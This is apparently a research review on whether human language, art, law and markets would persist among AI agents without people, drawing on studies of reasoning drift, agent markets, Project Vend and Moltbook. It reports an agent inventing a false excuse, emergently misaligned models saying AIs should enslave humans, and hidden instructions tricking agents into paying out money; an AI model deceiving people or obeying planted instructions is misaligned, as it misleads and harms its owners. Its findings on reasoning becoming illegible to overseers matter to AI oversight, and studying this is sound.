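Translation between model families works in some settings. Wenzel matched concepts between two families correctly 92% of the time, and *StateBridge* describes a way to align the internal states of different models without further training. But a hundred kinds of model would need 100 × 99 = 9,900 separate translators, one for each direction between each pair, and adding another kind would require 200 more. With a shared language, each kind would have to learn only that language. Deng and colleagues say that deployed agents exchange text because it is the only representation all models agree on.

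Changes to a model over time create the same problem as differences between designs. A retrained model may be unable to use vectors that an older version saved, but it can still read an old contract. AIs that wanted records to outlast their current designs would have a reason to keep them in some fixed public code.

This suggests that copies of the same AI would use vectors among themselves and something like words with everyone else. Liu similarly recommends that engineers today use vectors between closely linked agents with compatible designs, and text for communication between organisations. A single dominant AI could probably give up most words, but rival AIs would need a common language, and English would start with the advantage of billions of existing documents.

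### Whether training makes written reasoning unreadable

Models may keep using words but stop using them as people do. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it. A model that wrote "purple" whenever it meant "divide" could therefore earn full reward as long as its answers were right. It would do badly in imitation training, which compares every word with an example.

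Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, compared the two methods on three small models and one set of school maths problems. They trained each model five times with each method. To measure readability, they showed other models the start of a solution, without the question, and asked them to guess its final answer.

Two of the models could solve hardly any of the problems before training, so they had to learn something new. Their reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. The third model could already solve about 61% and mostly needed to learn to stop after answering. Its reasoning stayed as readable as with imitation. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the wording drifts when a model has to discover new ways to solve problems.

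The models' language also drifted in a different direction in each training run. When models trained with reinforcement learning differed only in the random details of their training, their reasoning was harder for one another to follow than was the case among imitation-trained models. If reinforcement learning were pushing them all towards a better language, their reasoning should have become easier for one another to follow.

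The paper also contains a proof that limiting drift always limits the best reward a model can get. Its definition of drift is broad, covering the answer as well as the reasoning and counting any departure from the probabilities of human language. People occasionally get 7 × 8 wrong, so a model that explained the calculation in flawless English and always answered 56 would have drifted infinitely far. The proof therefore does not establish that clear reasoning must hurt performance, or how much readability a capable model has to lose. There is some experimental evidence of a trade-off. Sullivan and Koller recount that DeepSeek's developers penalised a model for mixing Chinese and English in its reasoning, which made it easier to read but somewhat less accurate.

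Larger models also seem to drift from ordinary language, without much gain. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) gave 14 models difficult science questions. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes reasoned in near-gibberish before answering in normal prose. In one chemistry problem, a model apparently wrote "benz Sibelius" for the molecule benzyne.

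Jose cut off one model's reasoning at the point where it became unreadable and made it answer at once, which led to 36% more wrong answers. The cut also removed everything the model would have worked out afterwards, so this result doesn't show that the unreadable text was useful. In a second test that avoids this problem, Jose collected 100 answers to each question from the same model and found that answers with unreadable reasoning were right about as often as those with readable reasoning.

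Developers often intervene, so it is harder to say what would happen if nobody did. In *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong forum discussion, some commenters blame the strangest examples on faulty training, which they say companies will fix because it brings no benefit. OpenAI's o3 model used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. Others reply that many models stay readable only because their developers trained them on readable reasoning. One compares the drift to private notes written in a shorthand that changes over the years until nobody else can read it.

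The comparison with notes fits the experiments well. A language keeps its meanings when somebody has to understand it, and nobody had to understand the models' reasoning during this training. If AIs displaced people, the language of their private reasoning would probably keep changing for the same reason. The language of messages and contracts would be more likely to keep its meanings, because these would still have readers.

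### Conventions without a leader

AI agents can settle on shared conventions by themselves. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes a naming game played by groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, two random agents chose a name from the same list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had access only to its own last few rounds and had no information that it belonged to a larger group. The whole population still came to use one name.

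The researchers supplied the list of names, the pairings and the points, but did not choose which name won. The winner was still not random. Some populations strongly favoured particular names even though the agents, tested one at a time, had no preference between them. Human groups do something similar. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which large groups of people invented categories for unfamiliar things, and weak individual leanings were enough to pull whole groups towards similar categories.

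A small group of agents that always used a different name could also convert everyone else once the group was large enough. If some AIs refused to follow an inherited convention, AIs might therefore abandon it more easily than the earlier switching-cost calculation suggests.

Naming is the easy case, because everyone gains from agreeing. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a harder one in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents shared a lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decided how much to catch and then talked, and the remaining fish doubled, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. The agents could take 10 tonnes each forever, since the remaining 50 would grow back to 100. But if each took 15, the remaining 25 would grow to only 50, and the same catch the next month would empty the lake.

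"Cooperate or Collapse" (Piatti et al., 2024) tested whether groups of AI agents built on language models could share a simulated fishing lake without exhausting it. Most of the models emptied the lake. Across this and two similar problems, even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs, although the training data for all of them presumably included accounts of overfishing. The models did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. They could use this old human argument when given it, but most did not raise it themselves.

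Whether cooperation lasts can also depend on which model the agents run on. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let groups of 12 agents give resources to one another, with each gift worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. After each round, the richer half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, while those running on GPT-4o did not. When agents could give up resources to punish others, the Claude agents used this option to do even better. All the models had learned from similar human writing, which suggests that such writing alone doesn't determine which norms survive selection.

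Agents can run larger institutions if somebody sets the institutions up first. In *Project Sid*, the company Altera (2024) put groups of ten to more than a thousand agents into the video game Minecraft. The agents took up different jobs, paid taxes and voted to change the tax law. But the researchers had written the first tax law, designed the voting procedure and planted agents to campaign for or against taxes. The experiment is decent evidence that agents can keep such institutions running, but it provides little evidence about whether they would start any.

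### A market with bad shoppers

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a market for AI agents. Typically, 100 agents acted for customers who wanted, for example, a meal or home repairs, and 300 acted for businesses. The researchers provided a search tool, messages, formal offers and payments, and the agents dealt with one another in ordinary language.

The better models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did much worse when they had more options to consider. All the models strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering something better. Manipulative businesses also got some models to send them every payment.

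These agents had inherited how people talk in a market, including the enquiries, quotes and polite acceptances, but not the habit of comparing prices, which is what makes markets useful. If buyers accept the first offer whatever the price, nobody can learn from prices that tin is scarce, and a cheaper supplier has no reason to enter the market.

The failure might not last, because these agents were spending other people's money and lost nothing by wasting it. AIs that had to live on what they earned would lose resources whenever they took a bad first offer, so selection would favour better shoppers, and it might also favour businesses that were better at tricking them.

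### Pictures and conversations that run by themselves

When AI models pass a picture back and forth, most of what made it distinctive disappears. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected a model that draws pictures from descriptions to one that describes pictures. The first drew a picture, the second described it, the first drew a new picture from that description, and so on for 100 rounds. The researchers ran 700 of these loops, starting from many different prompts.

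Nearly all of them ended up with one of 12 kinds of picture, such as a lighthouse in a storm, a grand interior or a city at night. The researchers call the results "visual elevator music". Changing the models or making their choices more random didn't prevent it.

The surviving pictures still show subjects from human culture, such as lighthouses, but the variety disappeared. Each description left out details, and the next picture filled the gaps with whatever was most common in the training data. Human artists copy too, but some of them get bored with repeating a subject, and audiences reward something new. The loop of describing and redrawing pictures had no audience and no reward, so it tests what happens to inherited art when nobody wants anything from it. Rival AIs that used original work to demonstrate their ability would have a reason to avoid common subjects like the lighthouse.

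Conversations between AI systems can converge in the same way. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic let two copies of the model talk to each other about anything they liked. According to the model's *System Card*, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence in at least 90% of conversations. Many conversations then moved to thanks and spiritual remarks, then emoji, and finally near-silence. Anthropic said it had not trained the model to do this.

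A slight leaning toward a topic can produce such a result. Suppose each turn raises the odds of a topic by 20%, because each copy picks up what the other has just said and adds a little. A topic that starts with a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99. After 30 turns the odds are 1.2³⁰ ≈ 237 times as high, which gives the topic a 71% chance. The leanings of two different models might partly cancel out, but copies have the same leanings.

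The spiritual talk may well be a by-product, perhaps of training a model to be warm, curious and agreeable. The functional view would not predict it, since two AIs with work to do gain nothing from exchanging emoji. The shedding view doesn't quite predict it either, because the copies, when left alone, exaggerated a few human habits and dropped the rest instead of becoming terse calculators.

Training new models on old models' output can narrow the range of what they write more permanently. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a language model on text from the one before. Rare words and unusual phrasings disappeared first, and after several generations much of the text was nonsense. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in the training data greatly reduced the damage. AIs that wanted to preserve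 human culture would therefore have good reason to keep the originals rather than rely on one another's versions.

### How far trained values carry over

AIs might also keep human values if developers train those values into them firmly enough. But training covers a limited range of situations, and a world without people would be far outside that range.

Some training carries over to quite different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a different task, a test that put them into fictional dilemmas of their own. Stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also raised the test score but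 made no difference in separate audits. The models seem to have learned more from the reasons for the right answers than from practising the answers themselves.

Training on a narrow task can also cause bad behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model gave hostile or harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including remarks that AIs should enslave humans. When they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something from the apparent motive for writing it.

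The overall record is less encouraging than these two results. Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, since they concern a few kinds of training and a few tests. Lindsey's judgement covers more of what Anthropic has tried, so it is the better guide to what would happen by default.

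When training fails to carry over to new situations, a model may fall back on what it learned from human writing, which includes greed and revenge as well as kindness. Its behavior might then seem familiar without being what anyone hoped to pass on.

Some values are also ambiguous in a way that current use can't reveal. An AI that has learned to be honest with its users might have learned to be honest with people, or with anyone it deals with. Both rules produce the same behaviour as long as its users are people, but only the second calls for honesty when there are only other AIs to talk to. Developers could add training cases in which a model deals only with other AIs. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, explaining why honesty matters in those cases would help more than adding many examples of it.

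## What AI agents in use do now

Companies and hobbyists already let AI agents work, trade and chat with one another outside laboratories. Each agent has an owner, who chose its model, wrote its instructions and can switch it off. Their behavior shows which human practices are convenient while people own, train and pay for AI systems. An agent may use English, dollars or contracts only because its owner does, so we can't infer from its behavior what AIs would keep after displacing people.

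### The formats agents use with one another

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) lists three of the standard ways businesses can connect agents. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents coordinate without a person in between, Microsoft's AutoGen runs teams of agents, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools and increasingly to each other. Agents that use A2A or MCP normally send JSON, a text format made of labeled fields. A field called "price" might hold a number, and a field can also hold an ordinary sentence.

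Agents also write to each other in plain English. In an Anthropic experiment with AI-run shops, the agents discussed business strategy on Slack, an office messaging service. They all ran on the same model, which made them the best placed to exchange vectors instead of text. But Anthropic had given them a text channel, which also let its staff read their messages.

None of these systems has replaced words with vectors. A company's own agents could be exchanging vectors without outsiders knowing, but agents with different owners and models would still need a way to translate each other's vectors.

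Agents replace English with rigid formats for routine messages. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, analysed 2.19 million posts from its first 61 days and found that 62.8% were financial transactions. Most of these were short lines of JSON, typically 78 characters long, that claimed a quantity of some digital token. The remaining posts were in natural language and typically 630 characters long. People similarly use order forms for some purposes and letters for others. However, outside developers designed the token format to be read by a program that credited the tokens, so the agents had not decided to give up words.

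People staged a widely shared Moltbook post that seemed to rally AI agents to invent a secret language, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*.

### Shops and second-hand goods

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that a Claude model called Claudius ran in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then switched to newer models, gave Claudius better records of costs and customers, and opened shops in New York and London. After these changes, weeks with losses became rare.

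They also gave Claudius a manager, another agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash. It mattered here that the manager had the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper, although Evans and colleagues argue that institutions depend on roles, whoever fills them. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, partly because its job was clearly separate.

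Checklists were among the most useful changes, and better research tools also helped a lot. Claudius had previously made hasty, overoptimistic promises when customers asked for new products. Under the new procedure, it had to research the price and delivery time before replying. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters". The result modestly supports the functional view, because the procedure made up for a weakness that AIs and people share. But people imposed the procedure, and a more careful model might not need it.

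Even with a shop to run, Claudius and Cash also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", much as the two copies of Claude Opus 4 did when Anthropic left them to talk freely. Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer instructions. A company that had to pay for its own computing would also have had a reason to stop it.

Agents can also trade on behalf of people who want different things. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had a $100 budget. The agents then haggled in ordinary language, with no set procedure and no human help. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

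Anthropic ran three more versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, it gave some people the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and owners who don't notice that an agent makes bad deals have little reason to replace it.

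Some of the agents' behaviour was plainly inherited from people. One Claude agent apologised for a slow reply and explained that it had been busy moving house. An apology might help a sale, but the explanation was false, and Anthropic suspects that the agent was imitating a person writing online. Other odd behaviour came from instructions. One agent bought itself 19 ping-pong balls because its owner had told it to buy itself something.

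### Payments of a few cents

Card payments don't suit agents that buy things for three cents, because the fee can be higher than the price. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol for such purchases. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code reserved in the 1990s that hardly anyone used.

FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) explains how AI agents buy data online. An agent requests data from a website, and the site returns code 402, a price, a payment address and the currencies it accepts. The agent's digital wallet signs a payment, usually in a token worth one US dollar, and the site sends the data. The agent needs no account and no human approval for the purchase.

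The best figures on use come from Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency. By September 2026, agents had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's own payment network. Across all networks, they had made over 165 million payments worth more than $50 million. The number of payments makes this market look much bigger than it is, because 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less, although the average was about 30 cents. If that share holds on every network, the small payments add up to at most $14 million, and the other 13% made up at least 70% of the money.

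Agents most often buy answers from language models, followed by data and web searches, for tasks that people have set. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that repeated top-ups of agents' wallets suggest developers are making such purchases part of everyday work. The money comes from people and goes to companies that people own, which is very different from the closed loop of machine firms in Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*.

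The protocol shows that engineers can remove the account, the card and the person who approves the purchase when the customers are machines. They kept the price because sellers still need to know whether a request is worth serving, and the dollar because sellers have bills to pay in dollars. The reason for keeping prices could apply among AIs alone, but the reason for keeping dollars depends on a human economy.

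### A social network for agents

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, where AI agents post in topic-based communities, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Nearly all the agents use OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf. Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents when Meta bought it in March 2026, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

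*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented by October 6, 2026, far fewer than had registered. Activity peaked at about 124,000 agents a week soon after the launch and then fell by more than 90%, though the platform still received roughly 10,000 posts a day. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the first 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

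Leaving out the token transactions, Ayan found that 29% of posts were about AI tools and how agents coordinate. Another 11% were about cryptocurrency and finance, 9% about the platform itself, and 7% about consciousness and identity. The tone was mild. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, used a program to label the main emotion in each post from the first 12 days. Curiosity was the most common label after neutral, at 10.4%, and anger was the main emotion in only 63 of more than 200,000 posts. They suggest that this reflects how developers train models to avoid hostility.

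Agents on Moltbook behaved like people in some respects but not others. De Marzo and colleagues found that a ten-hour-old post gained comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, a pattern researchers had also found on Twitter. But a discussion with ten times as many comments got only about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented on a post by the first in only about 1% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks.

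The similarities are weak evidence that agents keep human social habits. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that some of the same broad patterns appear in many kinds of network. Attention to a post will fade on any site that shows new posts first, whoever is reading. The lack of mutual attention is more informative, because people return comments partly to make friends, whereas most of these agents seem to have responded to whatever they were shown.

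### Religion, jokes and rules

Moltbook's best-known religion is Crustafarianism, which holds lobsters sacred and describes a change of mind as moulting a shell. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), its community was one of 50 about religion and had 153 posts and 51 subscribers. Its five principles include "memory is sacred" and "heartbeat is prayer". In OpenClaw, a heartbeat is the signal that wakes an agent every few hours to check for things to do. Crustafarianism therefore adapts human religion to an agent's circumstances, or to what a person imagined those circumstances to be.

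The jokes fit agents' circumstances too. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* quotes a post in which an agent has turned a 47-page document into a splendid summary with headings and key insights. Its human asks whether the summary could be shorter, and the agent says it is deleting its memory files. The joke is an office worker's complaint about the boss, adapted to an agent's situation. A person's post about it on X drew more than two million views, so it reached a large human audience.

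*Agents in the Wild* counted 99,952 mentions of governance among 27,269 agents and concluded that they had developed human-like institutions within days. But the count shows only that agents discussed governance, not that they built institutions. Ruan gives a better indication of how well the agents worked together, citing a finding that they succeeded at 6.7% of cooperative tasks. Ruan would want a success rate of at least 25% as evidence that agents could sustain institutions.

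The closest thing to law was a habit of warning others. *MoltNet* (2026) cites Manik and Wang's finding that posts encouraging some action were more likely to draw replies cautioning against unsafe behaviour. Developers train models to give people such warnings, so the agents probably got this habit from training rather than from a need in their society.

### How much people wrote

It is hard to know which posts the agents wrote unprompted. A security flaw let outsiders post as any agent, and a Wiz researcher told Fortune (2026) that no one could verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Even an agent that writes its own posts follows a personality file that its owner can edit.

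Li tried to use timing to separate autonomous agents from human-influenced ones. An agent left alone should post at regular intervals, when its heartbeat wakes it, while a person intervenes at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours has the same average gap but scores more than 1. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as signs of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

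Posting regularity is a rough measure of human involvement, because a person can schedule posts at regular intervals and an agent left alone can post irregularly if its computer keeps crashing. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterward, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had more attentive owners, which is consistent with human involvement but doesn't show who wrote the posts.

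Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. None began with an agent whose timing looked clearly autonomous. The first post about Crustafarianism came from an agent with irregular timing, although Afisha Daily mentions a user who said that his agent invented the religion while he slept. Li adds that the post's absurd humour seems typical of a human author, but this is a poor argument because language models easily write absurd humour when asked.

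*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* noted that agents often wrote "my human", a phrase with no parallel on ordinary social media. Li traced the phrase to Moltbook's instructions for agents, which suggested sharing something they had helped their human with that day.

People clearly helped produce much of the content on Moltbook, but for most individual posts the evidence is too weak to tell whether a person was involved. Even the posts that agents wrote alone came from models trained on science fiction, sermons and Reddit. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that agents readily reproduce religion and humour, but it gives very little support to the idea that they need either.

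### Who is legally bound

AI agents already propose contracts, but courts hold people to those contracts. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* states that agents are not legal persons anywhere, and that the law treats them as tools, attributing their actions to their owners.

Project Vend shows that an agent's grasp of law can be partial. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for onions in January. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents each, with one side paying the other if the market price changed. Cash cancelled the plan after a colleague pointed out that the United States has banned onion futures since 1958. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, which was below California's minimum wage.

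The agents had learned the form of a contract but missed the legal limits on it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests that such mistakes happen partly because training a model to do well on average makes it better in common situations at the expense of rare ones. Newer models may know the law about onions, but they could still miss other obscure laws.

Websites for agents mostly hold owners responsible for their agents. DigitalToday, citing Business Insider, reports that Moltbook's original terms made the AI responsible for what it posted. This did little to help anyone an agent harmed, because an agent usually owns nothing that a court could take. Days after its sale to Meta, Moltbook changed the terms to make users fully responsible and to state that agents have no legal rights. The *Terms of Service* of Clawslist, a marketplace for agents, make agents responsible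 for their content and owners responsible for managing their agents, and disclaim liability for deals between agents.

Some sites use smart contracts, programs that hold money and release it automatically when certain conditions are met, but these can't easily decide whether work was good enough. AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service* disclaims the operator's liability for disputes about what a task required or whether the work met those requirements. This is the same problem as the "usable" steel, and the sites have left it to the parties and the ordinary courts.

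The law is less settled about which person should pay. Tech Policy Press' *Surprise the One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* discusses who is liable when hidden instructions trick an agent into sending someone $500 in cryptocurrency. The owner didn't order the payment, and the platform may have disclaimed responsibility. Anthropic says in *Project Deal* that legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf don't exist yet. But everyone who might be liable is a person or a company, so these disputes can't show whether AIs would hold one another to a contract.

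### Influence in both directions

AI is also changing the human culture that AIs inherit. Guilbeault and colleagues describe AI as both a mirror and an engine of culture. A language model trained on writing from one period can forecast some of the arguments that political partisans will make in a later crisis, because it has learned how they think. But people also write with language models, which changes the culture the models are used to measure. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that this will make culture harder to predict even as tools for describing it improve. It could also make culture easier to predict. If millions of people let a few models draft their emails, their writing might drift towards the same phrases, much as the pictures in Hintze and colleagues' loops drifted towards lighthouses.

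*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* to culture. AI systems can take over making stories and music, choosing what people see, and participating in the conversations through which people form their values. People may not notice a change in their culture the way they notice losing a job, because culture also shapes what they would object to. The paper offers no new measurements of how far this has gone. The harm would also be hard to test for, because people could be as satisfied with a captured culture as with a healthy one.

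Sahoo's main example is Sydney, a moody and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Journalists wrote about Sydney, their articles probably entered the training data of later models, and researchers found that they could prompt other companies' models to behave like it. Sahoo concludes that the character was spreading through AI training. That may be right, but a capable model can also play characters on request that don't appear in its training data. A better test would compare models trained with and without the articles.

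Brach and colleagues trained a model on AI agents' posts on Moltbook, then tested how well it avoids repeating common falsehoods. Its score fell from 36.6% to 18.7% after the heaviest training. But training the same model on a similar amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21.4%, and with the lightest training, Reddit did slightly more damage than Moltbook. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from training on forum posts, whether people or agents wrote them.

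## What results would tell the two views apart

An observation separates the two views only if it is much more likely under one than the other. An AI agent that haggles over a snowboard in English behaves as the functional view predicts, but the shedding view predicts nearly the same behavior, because the agent learned from human writing and works for a human owner.

Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely to be right, and that a certain result has an 80% chance under the functional view and a 60% chance under the shedding view. The result would then turn up in 80 of 100 worlds where the functional view is right, and in 60 of 100 where the shedding view is right. After seeing the result, they should think the functional view has an 80/140, or 57%, chance of being right. If the result had only a 10% chance under the shedding view, that figure would be 80/90, or 89%.

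Most results from models trained on human text multiply the odds by only 4/3, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 57%. Eight independent results of this kind would together be strong evidence, because they would multiply the odds by (4/3)⁸, or about 10. But results from eight models trained on the same internet text are not independent.

A more informative test is also riskier for the functional view, because a failed prediction lowers belief in it further. If a result has a probability of 0.8 under the functional view and 0.1 under the other view, and it does not appear, belief in the functional view falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, belief falls only to 33%.

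### Deciding beforehand what counts

Suppose some AIs stop suing one another, and a shared program automatically takes damages from cheats and pays them to victims. The two sides could disagree about whether this is still law. To prevent such disputes, they could write down beforehand what language, art, law and markets each do, and what would count as the human way of doing it.

| Feature | Work it does | Human form |
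|---|---|---|
| Language | Tells another agent something it doesn't know | Public symbols that combine, and that agents of other designs can learn |
| Art | Disputed (display, bonding or nothing) | Agents spend resources on making and attending to works that help with no other task |
| Law | Lets strangers rely on promises | Rules announced in advance, and a third party that settles disputes and can take something from the loser |
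| Markets | Moves goods to where they are worth most | Separate owners who trade at prices they are free to refuse |

Under this table, the automatic damages program would count as law only if it could settle a real dispute, such as whether slightly brittle steel is "usable". Otherwise it would be a functional equivalent, because it would serve the same function as law without having its form.

Each side would then give probabilities to three outcomes: the human form, an equivalent, or neither. Suppose the probabilities for law are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under the functional view, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 under the shedding view. If the two views start out equally likely, finding the human form would raise the probability of the functional view to 83%, finding an equivalent would lower it slightly to 40%, and finding neither would lower it to 25%. Setting these probabilities in advance would prevent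 either side from reinterpreting an equivalent afterwards.

The people who classify the outcomes should not know which condition each run came from. They should also settle their labels for behaviour before the main analysis. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated world with scarce food, did this by developing its labels on early runs and then fixing them. However, it used a language model to apply the labels, and a model trained on human writing might too readily classify a group of agents exchanging notes as a human institution such as a parliament.

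Even if both sides agree on the predictions, the results may not show which view is right. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* describes a large consortium's test of two rival theories of consciousness. The results partly supported both theories but confirmed neither.

### What each view predicts

The functional view does not predict that every feature survives everywhere. It predicts that a feature comes and goes with the need for it.

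| Feature | More agents | More alike | Better inspection | Less dependent on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Shared codes spread | Copies switch to vectors | Little change | Words stay, perhaps not English |
| Art | More display to strangers | Less display | Less display | Stays only if it does some work among AIs |
| Law | More rules | Fewer rules | Fewer cheats, but honest disputes remain | Stays |
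| Markets | More trade | Less trade if goals are alike | Fewer missed deals | Stay |

The shedding view agrees with most of the "more alike" column and differs mainly on the last two entries. On that view, inspection would make courts unnecessary, or let AIs merge and stop trading, and whatever is left of human habits would fade once people are gone. The most informative population would therefore have many agents with different goals, a good ability to inspect one another and no human customers. A functioning court in that population would count against the shedding view. Courts among agents that can't inspect one another would be weak evidence, because almost everyone would expect them.

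For language, who talks to whom matters more than the number of agents. *NeLLCom-X* (2024) describes simulations in which groups of more than a hundred agents split into dialects when each agent talked only to its neighbours. When groups with different languages met, simpler mixed languages developed. Dialects would be consistent with the functional view as long as agents that deal with each other can understand each other.

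Inspection might even give AIs a reason to express themselves clearly. In Glass's tournament, where players read each other's plain-English strategies, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. A cooperative player whose strategy was misread, and who was so denied a share, therefore lost about five times as much as it would have by sharing with the wrong player.

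Art is the hardest feature to predict, because proponents of the functional view disagree about what art does. But if music flourished among AIs that could inspect one another and edit their own loyalties, neither the signalling theory nor the bonding theory would explain it, and inheritance would be the likelier cause.

### Test one: remove the human examples

Researchers could remove every human example of a feature and see whether it comes back. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) did this with the number zero. They filtered numerals and mathematical symbols out of a large collection of web text, trained a small language model on the rest, and taught it sums that contained no zero except as the last digit of answers such as 10. The model could not do sums that used zero as a number. It improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples, and needed about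 half as many as it would have without learning language first. Models had no such trouble with other digits that the researchers held back in the same way.

The models' failure is weak evidence that AIs would never discover zero. People took more than 2,000 years to get from a Babylonian placeholder to a definition of zero as a number, and these models had one short training run.

Filtering training data also removes less information than it seems to. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which nobody is ever in check (*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, 2026). At the first check of a new game, these models' top-ranked legal reply was the move actually played 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained normally. They had learned most of what they needed from the rest of chess. Similarly, text without courts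 or contracts would still be full of promises, grudges and referees, so a model that reinvented courts after reading it would have had a lot of help from that text.

A stronger test needs agents trained on no text. The fruit market built by Johanson and colleagues is a good starting point. It has apple farmers and banana farmers, and each prefers the fruit it is bad at growing. An experimenter could remove the ready-made action for proposing swaps and leave only carrying, dropping, handing over and taking. In half the runs, every farmer would grow both fruits equally well and like them equally, so trade would bring no benefit. The experimenter would measure how much fruit the farmers exchange for other fruit, whether different pairs settle on similar exchange rates, and whether those rates change when half the apple trees disappear.

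If no trade appeared, it might have been too hard to discover. Johanson and colleagues penalized agents for going hungry, which the agents quickly learned to avoid. When the researchers removed the penalty, almost no trade developed and the agents earned less. They ate their fruit at once and never had any left to experiment with. So some runs should include a few agents that already know how to trade. If trade spreads from them, the others had merely failed to find it. If it dies out, it probably wasn't worth much.

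The planted habit needs a control, because agents might copy anything. Marosi and Antal used one when they taught chess models either the real rule for escaping check or a scrambled version that was just as hard to learn from scratch. Models that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. In the fruit market, the experimenter could plant an equally complicated habit that benefits nobody, such as swapping one apple for another. If only the useful swaps spread, imitation can't explain the difference.

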